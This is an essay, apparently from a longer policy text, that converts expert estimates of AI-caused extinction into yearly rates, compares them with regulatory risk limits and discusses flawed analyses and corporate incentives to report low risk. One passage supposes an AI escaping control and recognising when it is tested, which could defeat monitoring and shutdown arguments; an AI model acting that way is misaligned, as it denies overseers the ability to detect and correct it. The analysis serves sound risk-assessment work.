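The risk of loss of control cannot be estimated from past frequency, because there is none. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates of such risks must rely heavily on experts, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done for some reactor risks. But nuclear experts usually fill gaps in a model that also contains measured failure rates, while experts on AI takeover must rely on judgment for nearly the whole chain of events.

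Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years dates from September 2026. As Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports, it followed the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Exactly 10 percent over ten years, at a constant rate, is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105 per year

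The yearly risk is unlikely to be constant. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards. If the risk were negligible for five years and then constant for five more, it would be about 2.1 percent in each of the later years. A system could then meet a yearly limit today and far exceed it in 2032.

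Others share Hubinger's concern without giving their own estimate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The mathematician Gowers observes that some circles don't consider a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years an extreme view, but he is too uncertain to defend any particular position.

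Sceptics give far lower figures. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 0.01 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. The table converts these figures to constant yearly rates. LeCun's figure has no stated period, so the table uses a century.

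| Estimate | Yearly rate | Multiple of Russell's limits | Multiple of the extended British line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in five years | 6.9% | 6.9 million to 69 million | 57 billion |
| Hubinger, 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 1 million to 10 million | 8.7 billion |
| AI experts in the tournament, 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | 39,000 to 390,000 | 320 million |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.0049% | 4,900 to 49,000 | 41 million |
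| LeCun's upper bound, 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 to 1,000 | 830,000 |

Even the superforecasters' estimate is thousands of times higher than Russell's limits. LeCun's figure is only an upper bound, so it is consistent with a risk within those limits.

Nobody can yet score these forecasts, and success with other questions is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction. The superforecasters had also given AI only about a 2 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did win one by then. They underestimated the pace of AI progress, while the forecasters in the biology trial overestimated its practical effect. The first mistake could make an estimate of catastrophic risk too low, and the second could make it too high.

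### When the analysis itself is wrong

A developer might one day produce a careful analysis that puts the risk of extinction at one in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should simply adopt such a figure, because it is the probability of catastrophe only if the analysis is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

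Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at about 1 in a billion, but the argument for that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening given such a flaw, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1 in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

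A one in a thousand chance of being flawed is optimistic for most analyses. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Experts also make mistakes when lives are at stake. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

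Small chances of error add up over a long argument. The analysis that put the Brookhaven collider's risk below 2 in a billion per year had about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 percent, more than a million times the bound. Some collider physicists have given even smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. A figure like that can describe what a theory implies, but no one can be that sure the theory is correct.

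The strictest limits are almost impossible to satisfy with a single argument, because the argument itself may be flawed. If an analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, a developer could meet the extended British line only if the chance of extinction given a flaw were below about one in a billion.

Combining independent arguments can support a lower risk estimate. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion. The later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments: any tiny black holes would evaporate, harmful ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge in the way required, and existing stars would not have survived if such black holes were dangerous. An AI developer might similarly argue that a model lacks the ability to escape, that monitoring would catch an attempt, and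 that people could shut the model down. But these arguments are not independent if all three rely on the same tests and the model can recognise when it is being tested.

The possibility of error affects high estimates much less than very low ones. If there is a 50 percent chance that Hubinger's reasoning is worthless and the true risk is negligible, the estimate falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. A similar doubt about an estimate of one in a trillion can raise it by a factor of a million or more.

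One objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. But researchers have described many ways advanced AI could escape control, and few of them think that not building it carries the same risk of extinction.

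### The incentive to report a low number

Some errors in risk estimates come from bias. Ord and colleagues warn that people who build a model with a desired answer in mind tend to reach it, whether they are advocates hoping to show safety or protesters hoping to show danger. An AI company that assesses its own product has a financial interest, worth billions of dollars, in a low estimate.

A company wouldn't need to lie to get a low risk estimate. Suppose its risk model multiplies ten uncertain factors, and half the best guess is still a defensible value for each. Choosing the lower value every time reduces the result by a factor of 1,024, although an auditor who checked any single factor would find nothing unreasonable. The company could also leave out scenarios that seemed too speculative. Both choices are hard to detect when there are no accident records to check the result against.

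Assessors can limit this bias in several ways. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two repeatedly criticize each other's work. *Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the people who imagine catastrophes independent of those who estimate the probability and cost of those catastrophes. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors keep the highest estimate that remains after discussion, which protects against wishful thinking but can exaggerate the risk if one assessor is unduly alarmed.

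Incentives can also favour high risk estimates. A warning attracts attention and research funding, and may suggest that a company's technology is more powerful than its competitors'. But a regulatory limit gives companies a direct reason to produce estimates below it, and a stronger one as the penalty for exceeding it increases. Companies may therefore estimate risk more honestly when they publish voluntarily today than they would if the estimate determined whether they could release a product.

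### Whether the gap survives these errors

Hubinger's estimate is so far above Russell's limits that even a large error may not change whether the risk exceeds them. If the estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 1,000 to 10,000 times the limits.

Allowing for disagreement among experts doesn't bring the estimated risk within the limit either. If a regulator gives Hubinger's estimate a 10 percent weight and assumes there is otherwise no risk, the average is still about 0.1 percent per year, which is 100,000 times Russell's more lenient limit. The average would meet that limit only if Hubinger's estimate had a weight of less than one in a million. The flawed-analysis argument makes such confidence that the estimate is wrong hard to defend, because a sceptic's reasoning would have to be almost certainly free of error.

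The best reply is that a judgement unsupported by a tested model can be wrong by any factor, not just by a thousand. The rows of the table are not independent, since many of the experts have read the same books and heard the same arguments. People also tend to answer in round percentages, and someone who considers an event extremely unlikely may write 1 percent with no reason to prefer it to one in a million. Averaging can't correct for this, and the most alarming estimate dominates the result. A regulator who followed that rule for every technology would have to act on any frightening prediction that someone could make sound plausible.

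This reply weakens the case that the risk is 1 percent per year, but it doesn't show that the risk is below one in 100 million. Under British rules, the operator of a hazardous plant has to demonstrate that the plant is safe, and uncertainty does not count in the operator's favour. If regulators applied the same burden of proof to advanced AI, a developer would fail for lack of evidence even if its system were safe.

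Every developer of such a system would fail the test, so it couldn't distinguish careful developers from reckless ones. A company that cut its system's yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to 1 in 100,000 would have made it a thousand times safer, but the risk would still be a thousand times Russell's more lenient limit.
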